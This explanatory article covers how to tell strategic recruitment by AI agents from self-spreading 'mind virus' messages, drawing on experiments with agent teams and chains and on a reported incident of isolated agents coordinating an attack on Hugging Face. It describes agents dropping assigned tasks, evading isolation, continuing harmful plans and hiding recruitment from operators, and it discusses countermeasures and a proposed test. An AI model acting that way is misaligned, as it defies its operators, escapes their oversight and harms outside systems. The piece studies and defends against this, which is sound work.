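# How to tell strategic recruitment from self-spreading messages among AI agents

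## Two ways an idea can spread among AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) decides what to do next, such as which command to run, which file to edit or whom to message. Developers often run agents in groups. Several may share one software project, and thousands may post on the same site. Agents in a group read each other's messages, and a goal or belief that one agent holds can appear in the others.

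*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents running on Google's Gemini that had been given an ordinary coding job. One agent messaged its teammates that their real work was liberating AI systems and asked them to adopt five principles, including propagation. Teammates agreed and dropped their coding tasks. In some runs, they then discussed how to convert the agents that had not yet joined.

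Someone who had only the message log could explain this in two ways. The agent may have had a goal and expected its teammates to help achieve it. Or agents may tend to repeat this kind of wording, so that it fills the log whatever their goals are. In this experiment, the researchers had put both the goal and the urge to spread it in the first agent's instructions. Someone reading the log of a real deployment would not have that information.

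### Recruiting as a means to an end

A strategic recruiter is an agent that wins others over because it expects their help to serve its goal. It predicts that it is more likely to succeed with more agents working on the goal, or with one particular agent that holds a permission it lacks. Sending a message takes little effort, and the agent has reason to send one if the expected gain from a convert outweighs that effort and the risk of exposure.

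Hardly any of this depends on what the agent's goal is. Philosophers call the pattern instrumental convergence, an idea largely due to Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. Some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final ones, so an observer can predict part of what an agent will seek without knowing its final goal, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The examples in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) include acquiring resources and preserving one's own goals. Helpers are one such resource. In a company's network of agents, only a few deal with the outside world, and Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that those further in may have greater powers. An outward-facing agent that wanted something done inside the network would have to persuade some of them to help.

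*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims that writers on the subject tend to conflate: that certain means would raise the chance of success for many goals, and that many agents will actually pursue those means. The second is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not always pursue one at the expense of the rest. An agent that cares about whales, its coding task and its operator's wishes may see that recruits would help the whales and still not try to recruit anyone. So an investigator needs evidence that the agent recruited because it expected recruits to help, not just that they would have helped.

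Such evidence exists for one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a coordinating agent appointed "recruiters", which persuaded other agents to risk ruining their own tasks by running experiments that would give the group information. Together the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

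### Copies that ask for copies

A message can also spread without anyone reasoning like this. Chain letters are the standard illustration. VanArsdale (1998) collected more than 900 dated examples in *Chain Letter Evolution*. The most familiar kind promises good luck to readers who copy the letter and send it on, and bad luck to those who do not. Billions of these circulated in the twentieth century.

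Suppose two letters carry the same prayer, but only one asks the reader to send out five copies. If a quarter of its readers comply, each copy produces 1.25 new ones on average, and after ten rounds about nine are in circulation for every one at the start. Readers of the other letter copy it only if they happen to think of it. Before long nearly every letter in the post asks for copies, even if nobody wanted that. The readers who complied wanted good luck or feared bad luck. Five copies spread the letter equally well whether or not the sender cares about spreading it.

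In *The Power of the Meme Meme*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (1997) analyzes a chain letter she received when she was about ten. It told her to send a postcard to the first name on a list of six and to pass the list on to six more people. Blackmore calls the request to pass it on the hook and the postcards promised in return the bait. Other letters use threats. Hooks, bait and threats are all spread-urging content, the part of a message that asks or pushes the receiver to pass it on. The rest of the message, such as a belief, a goal or an action to perform, is its payload.

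Blackmore draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the biologist Richard Dawkins, who coined "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that people copy from one another. On their account, selection follows wherever copies resemble their originals, vary, and sometimes fail to survive. Messages among agents can meet all three conditions, because agents copy messages when they repeat them, alter them when they paraphrase, and keep only part of what they read. A transmissible variant is a version of a message, persona or goal that is common because agents or people pass it on more than competing versions, whether or not anyone intends this. A host is an agent or person that has taken up a message and may pass it on.

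People who write about memes often say that a meme "wants" something. Blackmore permits this only as shorthand for saying that memes with a certain effect survive more often than memes without it. People's intentions can still matter. Most of the successful changes that VanArsdale traced began as deliberate innovations, though the people who made them probably did not foresee why they would work. Some highly successful changes began as copying errors.

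A host's good intentions are no evidence against selection either. The essay *Persona Parasitology* makes this point about Spiral Personas. Adele Lopez gave this name to chatbot characters, reported from 2025, that encourage users to post texts that recreate the characters. Such a character may sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that is common because it spreads aggressively.

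Both processes can occur in the same case. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally writes a note into long-term memory so that later instances will care more about this. Writing the note is strategic, but values that favour long-term influence also give each instance that adopts them a motive to pass them on. Over many rounds, these values should become more common than values that give no such motive, so a goal can be a transmissible variant because its hosts recruit for it. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang sees both processes in the Hugging Face incident. He cites an agent's reasoning that it should build a way to delegate work, and he also sees cultural transmission in Dawkins's sense, since later agents accepted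 an earlier agent's mistaken belief about how their task was scored.

### The mind virus experiments

The phrase "mind virus" predates LLMs. Goodenough and Dawkins (1994) applied it to a chain letter in *The 'St Jude' mind virus*. Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to transmit it onward, whether through active effort or unintentionally. Calling something a mind virus therefore doesn't specify why it spreads.

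Their experiments depend on how an agent keeps information. The model first receives a system prompt, a standing text that usually sets out the agent's role and rules. Messages and the results of commands accumulate after it. A context reset erases this accumulated text except for what the agent saved to files, so many agents keep notes in a memory file. Some agent software also gives the agent a file it can edit, and inserts that file into the system prompt at every start. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this file SOUL.md, after the convention in OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. If an agent copies a message into SOUL.md, the message comes back after the reset as part of the agent's instructions.

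The researchers used two settings. In one, six agents work on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One of them has the idea in its system prompt and can only send direct messages. At the end, another model reads the other agents' memory files and judges whether they now advocate the idea. In the other setting, called the virus chain, two agents meet, exchange messages over ten turns each, and then lose everything except their files. Agents that have taken up the idea become hosts and go on to meet new partners. A hop is the passage of a message from one host to a new one, and some chains ran to ten hops.

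As a rule of thumb, an idea passed along a chain, like a chain letter, tends to spread exponentially when each host meets more than 1/*p* other agents, where *p* is the probability that an encounter passes the idea on. If *p* is one half, the threshold is two other agents.

The researchers had an LLM generate variants of each message, scored them by how well they spread, and used the best to produce the next generation. The resulting messages also explicitly told agents to pass them on. The experiments therefore show that messages selected for spread can move through groups of agents. They show much less about why a particular agent passed a message on, and in particular whether it expected the agents it persuaded to be useful.

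### Whether capable agents would be full of memes

Daniel Kokotajlo raised the question in *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (2020), before LLM agents were in wide use. He compared memes in a human mind to the crew of a sailing ship. Knowing a ship's speed and the size of its hold helps predict where it will go, but knowing whether merchants or pirates are sailing it helps more. He suggested that if AI systems are similar, they may have no stable goals, because their goals would depend on which memes they currently carry. Their behavior in training would then be a poor guide to their behavior in deployment, where they would encounter memes their developers had not anticipated.

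Donald Hobson objected that humans being highly memetic gives no reason to think that AIs will be. Kokotajlo answered that he was raising a possibility and asking what would follow from it. Daniel Filan asked which population the memes would live in. A single very capable system surrounded by spreadsheets has no similar system to exchange memes with, whereas a large number of similar systems might form their own pool of memes, unlike human ones. This added to Kokotajlo's worry that a few early AIs would carry ordinary human memes and look well aligned, and that wide deployment would then create a new environment in which different memes spread. Groups of communicating agents are much closer to Filan's pool than anything that existed in 2020.

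The main reason to expect capable agents to resist messages that try to change their goals is instrumental convergence. An agent that cares about its goal has reason to keep it, since a later version with a different goal would not pursue the current one. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of always honouring contracts because others would then deal with it more readily. A larger weakness is that the argument applies only to messages the agent recognises as a threat to its goals. *Persona Parasitology* expresses hope that smarter AIs will be more aware of attempts to co-opt them and less willing to go along, but doubt that this will develop as fast as some strains can evolve.

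Experiments partly support the resistance view. In the coding team, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Sonnet 4.6 was also immune in the chain. When the researchers placed a self-spreading message in its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned its partner. But when the payload was an action to perform, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible in the chain as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. A short warning about mind viruses in the system prompt protected agents almost completely. Resistance evidently varies with the model's training, its instructions and the payload, and general capability predicts it only weakly.

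### Why the diagnosis matters

A recruiter spreads an idea because it expects to gain from doing so. If its operator changes the situation so that converts no longer help the recruiter, or so that recruiting damages its goal, it has reason to stop. It also has reason to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research considers intentional spread particularly insidious because the AIs try to get around countermeasures. A recruiter whose messages are deleted still has its motive and can write new ones.

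With a transmissible variant, the copies themselves are the problem, even if no host has a bad aim. An operator can stop the spread without changing any agent's goals by blocking enough copies, for instance by resetting agents' memories or keeping them separate. The operator doesn't have to block every copy, because the spread dies out once each host produces fewer than one new host on average. Timing matters more, and Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an operator may have to reset most of the infected agents at once, because any that remain can reinfect the others. Asking hosts about their motives would achieve little, since they might all truthfully say they mean well.

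An operator who mistakes a recruiter for a self-spreading message will filter out the known wording, and the recruiter will then make the same request in new words. An operator who makes the opposite mistake will shut down the agent that sent the most messages but leave its text in a shared file, where the next agent to open the file will pick it up. If the evidence is too thin to decide, Redwood Research's reasoning favours preparing for a recruiter, because safeguards that hold against an AI working to subvert them should also contain memetic spread. Redwood also proposes monitoring the model with a second copy that has no access to the first's long-term memory, which is useful in either case. The monitor cannot pick up a message stored in that memory, but without it the monitor may also fail to recognise some bad actions.

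## State what each explanation predicts

*Optimisation* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) describes two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. One is to predict what will work and act on the prediction, as a hacker does when looking for a way into a secure system. The other is selection, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Behaviour based on prediction tends to carry over to new situations, because the predictor can work out what to do in each one. Selected behaviour carries over less well, and it can occur without any intent to produce the result.

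A strategic recruiter relies on prediction, while a transmissible variant is common because of selection. An investigator can use two small models to check for this difference. Both models are simplified, and the example numbers are invented.

### When recruiting pays

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to approach a particular target, that is, to try to win it over. Call the target *j*. Let pⱼ be the probability that *j* joins and bⱼ the gain to the agent's goal if it does. Asking has a cost *c*, such as the time the agent spends on messages. It also brings an expected loss rⱼ, since *j* may report the agent, or may join and then pull the project towards aims of its own. Asking is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the cost and the expected loss together:

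pⱼ × bⱼ > c + rⱼ

These quantities are the agent's own estimates. An agent that overrates a target will approach it and gain nothing, so an investigator has to judge the choice by what the agent knew at the time.

For example, an agent might want to build a catalogue of whale calls, although its operator has given it other work. It could approach five other agents for help. The table below measures everything in hours of the agent's own work. Each approach takes one hour, mostly spent explaining the project, and the "cost and risk" column adds the expected loss to that hour.

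| Candidate | Chance of joining | Gain if it joins | Expected gain | Cost and risk | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive agent, which can open the recordings | 30% | 60 | 18 | 7 | Yes |
| First programmer | 60% | 20 | 12 | 4 | Yes |
| Second programmer | 50% | 20 | 10 | 4 | Yes, at first |
| Chat agent with no tools | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | No |
| Auditing agent, which reports to the operator | 10% | 40 | 4 | 16 | No |

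The agent first asks the archive agent, which will probably refuse but would save it the most work if it agreed. It never asks the chat agent, although the chat agent would almost certainly agree.

Suppose the archive agent and the first programmer both join. The first programmer can do most of the programming, so a second would save only six more hours. The expected gain from asking falls to three hours, which is less than the four hours that asking takes, so the agent stops with two recruits. If the first programmer had refused, the second would still have saved 20 hours, and the agent would have asked it next. A recruiter's next step therefore depends on whether the last agent it asked joined.

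The model also describes how a recruiter should respond to changes. If the operator starts reading a sample of messages and this adds seven hours of expected loss to every approach, the second programmer is no longer worth asking, but the archive agent and the first programmer still are. If someone else publishes a complete catalogue of whale calls, every bⱼ drops to zero and the agent should stop recruiting as soon as it finds out. Researchers can create such a situation on purpose with a devaluation test, which removes the value of an outcome and checks whether the behaviour that produced it stops.

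The gain from one more recruit does not always fall. If a group of agents decides by majority vote, the supporter who completes the majority may be worth more than all the earlier ones, and any after that are worth nothing. Some goals are so large that extra help stays useful throughout the period of observation. An agent's goal may also include spreading the message, as it did for the first agent in the mind virus experiments. Such an agent gains from every convert, so under the model it has no reason to stop until it runs out of targets. Endless recruiting is therefore evidence against strategic recruitment only if the investigator knows roughly how much help the goal requires.

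### When a message spreads by itself

A model of self-spreading messages can leave out the hosts' goals. An active host is one that passes the message on, and R is the number of new active hosts that each active host produces. R equals the number of agents a host contacts, times the proportion of them that adopt the message (the uptake), times the chance that an adopter passes it on. If a host contacts five agents, 40% of them adopt the message and 60% of those pass it on, R is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2. The number of active hosts then grows by a fifth in each round.

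Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use a similar model for unsafe plans that pass from one agent to another. In its simplest form, R is the number of times a host passes on its state before it recovers or someone resets it, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the plan. They studied contact and uptake separately. For contact, they examined how 14 public set-ups for testing agents keep parallel runs apart. In one common set-up, they passed fresh data between two containers (the sealed-off environments in which agents run) that shared no folder. Another set-up blocked the same attempt.

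To study uptake, they gave each agent a half-finished record of another model's harmful work, presented it as the agent's own earlier activity, and told the agent to continue. Across four models, agents carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of scenarios, compared with 0–5% when they had a normal task. Agents that rarely start something harmful may therefore readily continue it. But a stranger's message may be less persuasive than what looks like the agent's own unfinished work, and the experiment did not test whether the agents would pass the plan on. Wu and colleagues say that R has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be calculated from such a test.

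An agent can take up a message and still fail to pass it on. In the virus chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, some hosts saved the message in SOUL.md, the file that becomes part of an agent's instructions, while others saved it in an ordinary file. When hosts had used an ordinary file, the spread failed on the host's side in 68% of encounters, for instance because the host never mentioned the message, compared with 23% when they had used SOUL.md.

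When R is below 1, the spread dies out, but it can produce a cluster of hosts first. In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model, the cluster averages 1/(1 − R) hosts, counting the first, so a message with R = 0.8 reaches five on average. If an investigator finds five converted agents and then no more, a self-spreading message may have died out, rather than a recruiter having stopped.

### How the urge to share becomes common

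Now suppose two messages carry the same payload. The plain one has R = 1.2, as above. The other includes a request to share it, which raises the chance that a reader passes it on from 60% to 75%, and so raises R to 1.5. At the start, 1 copy in 100 includes the request.

In each round, the ratio of urging copies to plain copies grows by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, and 1.25 to the power of 21 is about 108, so the urging message makes up just over half of all copies after 21 rounds.

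How fast the urging message gains on the plain one depends only on the ratio between their values of R. If agents become harder to reach and both values fall by a third, to 0.8 and 1.0, the plain message dies away and the urging one holds steady. The urging message still accounts for more than half of the hosts after 21 rounds. The total number of hosts therefore doesn't reliably show selection, and an investigator has to count the versions separately.

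So far the copying has been perfect. Real agents paraphrase, and a paraphrase can leave out the request to share. Fidelity is how much of a message survives a hop unchanged. Biologists and game theorists combine selection with copying errors in the replicator-mutator equation, which appears in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) in this form:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ qⱼᵢ − φ xᵢ

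Here xᵢ is the share of all copies that are version *i*, and fⱼ is the fitness of version *j*, the rate at which it produces new copies. The probability that a copy of version *j* comes out as version *i* is qⱼᵢ, and φ is the average fitness of all versions, weighted by their shares. The sum covers all new copies of version *i*, both faithful copies of *i* and altered copies of other versions. The term after the minus sign is the rate at which new copies of version *i* must appear to keep its share constant as the whole population grows, so its share rises when they appear faster than that.

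Suppose that some copies of the urging message lose the request and become plain. Only the intact copies help the urging message grow. While it is rare, it gains ground only if 1.5 times the proportion of intact copies is more than 1.2, so it fails if more than one copy in five loses the request. If one in ten does, the urging message gains ground at first but levels off at half of all copies, because its faulty copies keep adding to the plain version. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* gives the general rule that a type becomes more common only if its fitness is above average and its mutation rate is small enough.

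A payload that doesn't affect how often a message is copied will persist only if agents copy it accurately. In some of the virus chains, the ideology faded while the messages kept spreading as well as before. A payload that entices agents to pass the message on is more likely to persist, because copies that lose it spread less.

Selection also requires variation. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they reproduce without any source of variation. A message that agents copy word for word can likewise spread fast without evolving, and content that urges agents to pass the message on will not become more common from one hop to the next.

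### Where the predictions differ

| Observation | Expected from a strategic recruiter | Counts against a recruiter | Expected from a transmissible variant | Counts against a variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | The agent seeks out targets that can help and skips willing ones that cannot | It knows what its targets can do and ignores it | Hosts offer the message to whomever they meet | Hosts pass over receptive contacts to reach useful ones |
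| Response to cost | When asking becomes riskier, the agent drops the least useful targets first | It knows about the risk and carries on as before | Spread falls only as far as contacts, uptake or passing on fall | Approaches to useful targets continue while others cease |
| Stopping | The agent stops once another recruit would add too little | It continues when recruits no longer help, or do harm | Spread continues until R falls below 1 or new hosts run out | Spread stops when the goal is met, with willing targets left |
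| Tailoring of the message | Arguments and requests fit the target's abilities and objections | The agent repeats a text that has already failed | Wording that spread before recurs, whoever the target is | New arguments that fit the target appear without any forerunner |
| Stability of the payload | The task stays the same while the wording varies | The agent is content with recruits who pursue something else | Parts that help copying persist and other parts drift | The task stays exact although agents paraphrase freely |
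| Growth of spread-urging content | Requests to share appear when more recruits would help, and then cease | Requests multiply after the agent has enough recruits | Requests become more common over many hops, up to a limit set by copying errors | Their share stays flat over many hops of accurate copying |

Some of these contrasts depend on what the agent knows. A recruiter that doesn't know what its targets can do will approach them more or less at random, and it will keep recruiting for a project if nobody has told it that the project is finished. The investigator should check what the agent had read before treating either behavior as evidence against strategic recruitment.

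Giving agents plenty of other work reduces spread under both explanations, because a recruiter has less time to spare and, in the virus chains, hosts with coding tasks often became distracted and forgot to pass the message on. A more informative test is to raise the risk of an approach equally for all targets and see which approaches disappear. General caution would reduce approaches to useful and useless targets alike, whereas a recruiter should stop approaching the useless ones first.

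A change of tone is weak evidence of tailoring, since LLMs adapt their style to almost any conversation. Some late messages in the virus chains also picked up phrases from the default text in the hosts' SOUL.md files. A change of substance is stronger evidence. A recruiter might offer the archive agent a reason to open the recordings and ask the programmer for code, and it might answer an objection it had not met before. The two explanations' predictions should differ most clearly in an unfamiliar setting where the usual wording fails. A capable recruiter can think of a different approach straight away, but if hosts only repeat what they received, the message can't spread there until a better version happens to appear and agents copy it.

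Requests to share may be less frequent in a recruiter's messages than in a chain letter. An agent that fears exposure may ask its recruits to keep quiet, or to tell only the archive agent. If it wants them to recruit others, its requests should depend on how much help it still needs.

### Observations that fit both explanations

Persuasive language is weak evidence of a persuader. A recruiter will try to write a convincing message, but selection also leaves convincing messages, because the unconvincing ones are not copied. *Optimisation* warns that someone who overlooks selection may underrate how much searching went into a solution. Here, a polished message may be the work of one clever author or what remains after many other versions were discarded.

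Fast growth doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. A message with R = 1.5 multiplies more than fiftyfold in ten rounds, and a recruiter whose recruits bring in others can match that. A slow start doesn't distinguish them, and neither does a sudden end, because both kinds of spread slow down once most of the reachable agents have converted.

Strategic recruitment and self-spreading messages can both produce a pattern in which a few agents account for most of the conversions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports an experiment with infectious messages among LLM agents in which a few agents did most of the spreading. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents. Early conversion of well-connected agents is also ambiguous, because a planner might target them, but any message that travels along the network's connections will tend to reach them early.

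A stated wish to spread would be expected both from a recruiter and from a host repeating a text that contains the wish. Its absence doesn't rule out either explanation, because a recruiter may hide its aims and a host may pass a text on without comment. A stated reason is stronger evidence of recruitment if it names the help the agent expects, such as access to the recordings, and if the agent's later choices fit it.

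### The economic and the evolutionary reading

Commenters on *Persona Parasitology*, another essay by Douglas, argued about which kind of model suits AI personas. One contrasted an "economic" reading with an "evolutionary" one. On the economic reading, parasitism is one of several tactics that a capable agent can choose to pursue its goals. The agent will use it for as long as it works, but when circumstances change, it may switch tactics and seem transformed, although its goal is the same. On the evolutionary reading, a persona's professed morals are irrelevant, and the only things that matter are which patterns gain more copies and what this takes from people.

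The commenter thought the economic explanation suited AI better. Developers produce AI models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights (its internal numbers) in small steps to improve its results. Copying the finished weights introduces no errors, so selection has no variation to act on. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that models evolve by being copied, but it is much weaker for messages, because agents alter them whenever they paraphrase them. The essay itself proposes that what replicates is a pattern of information held in models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom of it.

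Another commenter raised a harder problem for the evolutionary reading. Biological parasites change almost entirely through selection, but an AI that can model its audience could improve a message directly. A respondent described a middle ground between careful design and blind selection, similar to human culture. People developed elaborate ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked, through a collective process far more powerful than any individual brain. The respondent expected something similar with AI personas, but was very unsure. Individual AIs would reason through only a small part of the possibilities, and much of the adaptation would still come from selection.

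Writing about the evolution of AI systems, Boudry and Friederich argue that a process becomes less typically Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Applied to messages, this means an agent that rewrites a text for its next reader is directing the variation, even if copying still determines which texts become common. Signs of intelligent editing therefore don't rule out selection among the edited versions.

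The economic and evolutionary explanations predict different things when a tactic still produces copies but no longer serves the agent, or serves the agent without producing copies. Suppose that messages about the whale catalogue keep attracting new hosts after the catalogue is finished. The economic explanation predicts that the agent will drop the subject, while the evolutionary explanation predicts that the messages will continue because hosts still copy them. Now suppose that recruits are valuable but never recruit anyone themselves. An agent has every reason to keep recruiting directly, but a message that depends on its hosts to pass it on will disappear.

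The explanations also make different predictions about copies that have changed. The commenter who preferred the economic reading mentioned a computer game in which the player makes paperclips and ends up with near copies of itself that no longer want to make them. These copies are a success if judged by copying alone, but they do nothing for the goal, so the player's natural response is to destroy them. A strategic recruiter should likewise correct or abandon recruits that have taken up a distorted version of its project.

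An agent may also use selection deliberately. A commenter under *Optimisation* gave the example of someone who sets up an art contest because they expect it to produce good art. Similarly, a recruiter could send ten wordings of a message and reuse whichever brings in the most helpers. Selection would explain why that wording survived, but the recruiter would have decided what counted as success and could end the process once it had enough help.

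## Test whom the agent approaches

An agent that recruits strategically should pass over willing contacts that cannot help it, while an agent carrying a self-spreading message should offer it to any contact it meets. A researcher could test this by giving an agent contacts that differ in how useful they are, how readily they agree and how likely they are to report the approach, then recording which ones it writes to. This test is a proposal, but research on human recruiters shows why these three traits matter.

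### How human recruiters choose

Brady, Schlozman and Verba (1999) described people who recruit others into politics as rational prospectors, who look for people likely to agree and likely to be effective if they do. *Paths of Recruitment* (Nall, Schneer and Carpenter, 2018) quotes their comparison of recruiters to bank robbers, who go where the money is. *The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) explains that recruiters in this model look for visible traits that tend to go with the qualities they want, since they usually can't see how willing or able someone is. They also turn to people they already know, because they have better information about them and more influence over them.

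Hegghammer studied a much riskier kind of recruiting, by al-Qaida on the Arabian Peninsula, which operated in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006. One informer among its recruits could have endangered the whole group. The group published magazines and films online and its members were active in discussion forums, but Hegghammer found no account of it recruiting anyone online. Its leaders apologised to people who offered online to join, and encouraged them to form their own cells. In the summer and early autumn of 2002, one of its ideologues reportedly toured Riyadh's smaller mosques giving fiery speeches. Policing became stricter that October, and the group seems to have stopped looking for recruits in mosques. It preferred private gatherings, which the police could not observe and where most guests were sympathetic.

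Unlike a chain letter, which goes to anyone with an address, the group favoured recruits it could check. It trusted veterans of wars abroad most. At least 38 of its 69 best-known fighters had such experience, which was hard to acquire or fake. A recruiter could check a claim by steering the conversation towards foreign battlefields and listening for details only a veteran would know. Someone without the experience could still get in if a veteran vouched for him. The people who wrote in over the internet may have been just as willing, but the group had no safe way to check them.

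Hegghammer had no first-hand accounts from the recruiters, so he relied on the group's propaganda and on Saudi media interviews with captured members. Much of this evidence concerns who joined, which depends on who was available as well as on whom the recruiters wanted. South Asians and Arabs from other countries made up about a quarter of Saudi Arabia's residents, but Hegghammer's full sample of 260 people included no South Asians and only 12 non-Saudi Arabs. He attributes this partly to the recruiters, because South Asia and the Arab world both had fairly large jihadist communities. He also suspects that the recruiters were prejudiced as well as cautious.

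A selective agent may still choose its contacts poorly. Nall and colleagues model a petition canvasser as a gambler deciding which slot machine to play next. Suppose she expects one person in four to sign, but is only as confident as if she had asked four people. After a signature her estimate rises to two in five, and after a refusal it falls to one in five. When another neighbourhood looks better, she moves on. In the petitions they studied, from Wisconsin in 2005–06 and New York City in 1839, canvassers favoured people like themselves so strongly that they took inefficient routes. An LLM agent might likewise favour contacts whose descriptions resemble its own. An investigator who finds that an agent is selective therefore still has to find out what it is selecting for.

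### Setting up the choice

In a real deployment, the three traits tend to go together. An agent that controls an archive may also be busier and more closely supervised, and researchers can't tell from a log which of these put a recruiter off. They can avoid the problem by writing the descriptions themselves. Carnes (2016), in *Keeping workers off the ballot*, asked county-level leaders of the two main US parties to evaluate hypothetical candidates. The leaders clearly preferred white-collar professionals, even after he accounted for other relevant parts of the candidates' backgrounds. Cowgill and Perkowski (2024), in *Delegation in Hiring*, ran a field experiment on how recruiters who screen applicants for employers balance finding people the employer wants with finding people who will accept an offer.

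A test for AI agents could use the example of the agent that wants to build a catalogue of whale calls although its operator has given it other work. The agent gets a directory of eight contacts, one for each combination of three traits: whether the contact can open the whale recordings, whether it has a record of taking on side projects or usually declines them, and whether it forwards unusual requests to the operator.

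Between runs, the experimenters shuffle the names, the order of the list and the style of the descriptions, so that a preference for the first name on the list doesn't look like a preference for useful contacts. They also limit the agent to six messages, because without a limit even a careful recruiter might write to every contact that seemed harmless. They must check in the log that the agent read the directory before it chose. They should count only approaches made before the first reply, because an acceptance or a refusal changes who is worth asking next.

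The table below shows invented results for two agents, each tested in 100 runs. The last two columns give the number of runs in which the agent approached each contact.

| Can open the recordings | Likely to agree | Reports requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 90 | 84 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 | 80 |
| Yes | No | No | 70 | 46 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16 | 42 |
| No | Yes | No | 24 | 82 |
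| No | Yes | Yes | 6 | 78 |
| No | No | No | 10 | 46 |
| No | No | Yes | 4 | 42 |

To estimate the effect of a trait, the experimenters average the four rows that have it and subtract the average of the four that do not. Agent A approached contacts that could open the recordings 54% of the time and the others 11% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. The same calculation gives the other effects:

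| Trait | Effect on agent A | Effect on agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Can open the recordings | +43 | +1 |
| Likely to agree | +15 | +37 |
| Reports requests | −32 | −4 |

Each average comes from 400 opportunities to approach someone. If these were independent, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that usefulness or risk affects whom agent B approaches. But approaches within a run draw on the same six messages, so they are not fully independent, and a careful analysis would treat the run as the unit.

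Agent A behaves as a strategic recruiter should. Its results also fit the prediction that readiness matters more when a contact is useful, because the recruiter's inequality multiplies the chance that a contact joins by the gain if it does. Readiness raises agent A's approach rate by 22 points among contacts that can open the recordings and by only 8 among the rest, compared with 38 and 36 for agent B. This difference is weaker evidence than the main effects because agent A rarely approached useless contacts, so its rate among them could not fall much further when they were unready.

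### Which trait to rely on

Of the three effects, usefulness is the best evidence of strategy. Agents could favour receptive contacts without any plan, perhaps because a friendly description makes it easier to bring up whales. Training could also produce this habit. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* suggested that a chatbot trained to maximise engagement could learn to steer conversations towards vaguely spiritual nonsense when a user seemed susceptible. Avoiding contacts that report requests is more suspicious, but selection can explain that too. Operators may delete the copies of a message that reach an auditor, so versions that warn hosts away from auditors could last longer.

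Even a strong preference for useful contacts isn't enough to show strategic recruitment, because agents have many ordinary reasons to write to whoever runs an archive. As a control, the experimenters could keep the same directory but change the agent's goal. If the agent now wants to translate a manual, a technical dictionary is useful to it and the whale recordings are not. A strategic recruiter should then write mainly to the contact with the dictionary. If the agent still writes mainly to those with the recordings, something other than its goal explains the choice.

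Agent B could still be a strategist if its goal is to make as many agents as possible care about whales, since it would then make sense to start with the most receptive. The test can therefore provide good evidence that an agent is recruiting helpers, but an agent that ignores how useful its targets are may still be strategically seeking converts for their own sake.

### Mistaking uptake for choice

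Who adopted a message doesn't show whom the sender targeted, though it is easy to confuse the two. Suppose an agent sends the same text to ten idle agents and ten busy ones. Six of the idle agents adopt it, but only one of the busy ones does. The sender may seem to have targeted idle agents because six of the seven adopters were idle, but it approached both groups equally.

Susceptibility varied widely among models in experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. In the coding team, a message about AI welfare spread in nearly all the models they compared. A message about AI supremacy spread in fewer, and not in Claude Haiku 4.5, which readily took up the benign ideas. If someone broadcast both messages to a mixed group, the Haiku agents would end up adopting only the welfare message, even though every agent had received both.

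Susceptibility also depended on an agent's identity, task and setting. In the virus chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant with the default SOUL.md, but began to give in when the file contained only a statement that its soul was not yet defined. More generally, agents with no task or no defined identity were more susceptible. A distinctive personality was not enough to protect an agent, and one instructed to act as a pirate accepted the message in pirate slang. Agents were considerably less receptive when their instructions presented the exchange as part of a social network, because they trusted the sender less.

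Because tasks reduced spread mainly by distracting hosts, someone who saw only the low number of converts might give the targets credit for resisting a message that nobody had sent them. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore recorded whether each failure was due to the sender or the target:

| Host | Target infected | Failed at the sender | Failed at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
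| Later host with the message in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later host with the message only in ordinary files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Hosts with the message in SOUL.md infected their targets about three times as often as hosts with it only in ordinary files. Most of the gap came from how often hosts approached the target, counting every encounter that did not fail at the sender as an approach. Hosts with the message in SOUL.md approached the target in 77% of encounters, and 71% of those approaches succeeded. Hosts with it only in ordinary files did so in about 32% of encounters, and slightly more than half of those approaches succeeded.

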